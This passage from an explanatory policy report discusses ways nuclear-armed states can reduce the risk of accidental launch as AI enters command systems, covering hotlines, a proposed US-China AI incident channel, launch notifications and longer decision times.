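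Demonstrations are less promising. A government could let foreign officers watch a crew reject a false alarm, but it would choose the crew and the alarm. A successful demonstration would not prove what was connected to the missiles, and the same problem applies to a state that claims to have automated its forces.

Incident channels have the best record. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The two countries added nuclear risk reduction centres in 1987. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) notes that these centres operate around the clock and that American officials used them on 11 September 2001 to assure the Kremlin that the US defensive alert was not aimed at Russia.

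The US–China channel is far less developed. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Officers dismissed the November 1979 alarm in less than six minutes, so a channel through a regulator's office would be too slow for a similar case.

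A state may also not believe a message sent after a launch, because an attacker hoping to delay retaliation might claim that the missile was fired by mistake. Notice before a test launch is more convincing because the other side can use its sensors to check the missile's path against the announcement. Russia has launch-notification agreements with both the United States and China. The United States and China have none with each other, though China voluntarily notified the United States before missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests a three-way agreement, with a Chinese risk reduction centre to relay messages. The centre matters as much as the agreement because a notice can fail to reach the people watching the radar, as happened in Russia before the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995.

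Political quarrels can interrupt all of these arrangements. China suspended arms-control consultations with the United States after a single round in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information on its armed forces that a European agreement called for. War on the Rocks argues that such departures can at least give early warning that a rival's intentions have changed.

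A state can lengthen its own decision time without other states' agreement by ending plans to launch under attack or by making its communications network more likely to survive a first strike. Kimball wants all nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation, while Chambers and colleagues would answer that the possibility of a prompt launch helps deter an attack on American silos. Unlike a pledge about software, a longer decision time protects the state that adopts it even if its rivals don't believe it has done so, because its officers have more time to recognize a false alarm. Its rivals also benefit because they are less likely to be hit by missiles launched in error.

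Some versions of this measure are partly visible from outside. A state that stored its warheads apart from its missiles, as China long did with most of its own, would have to bring them together before it could fire. Foreign intelligence services might notice the movement, whatever software the command centre used. But China now seems to be moving towards a faster response, and the Shenzhen declaration does not call for any of the three states to slow down.
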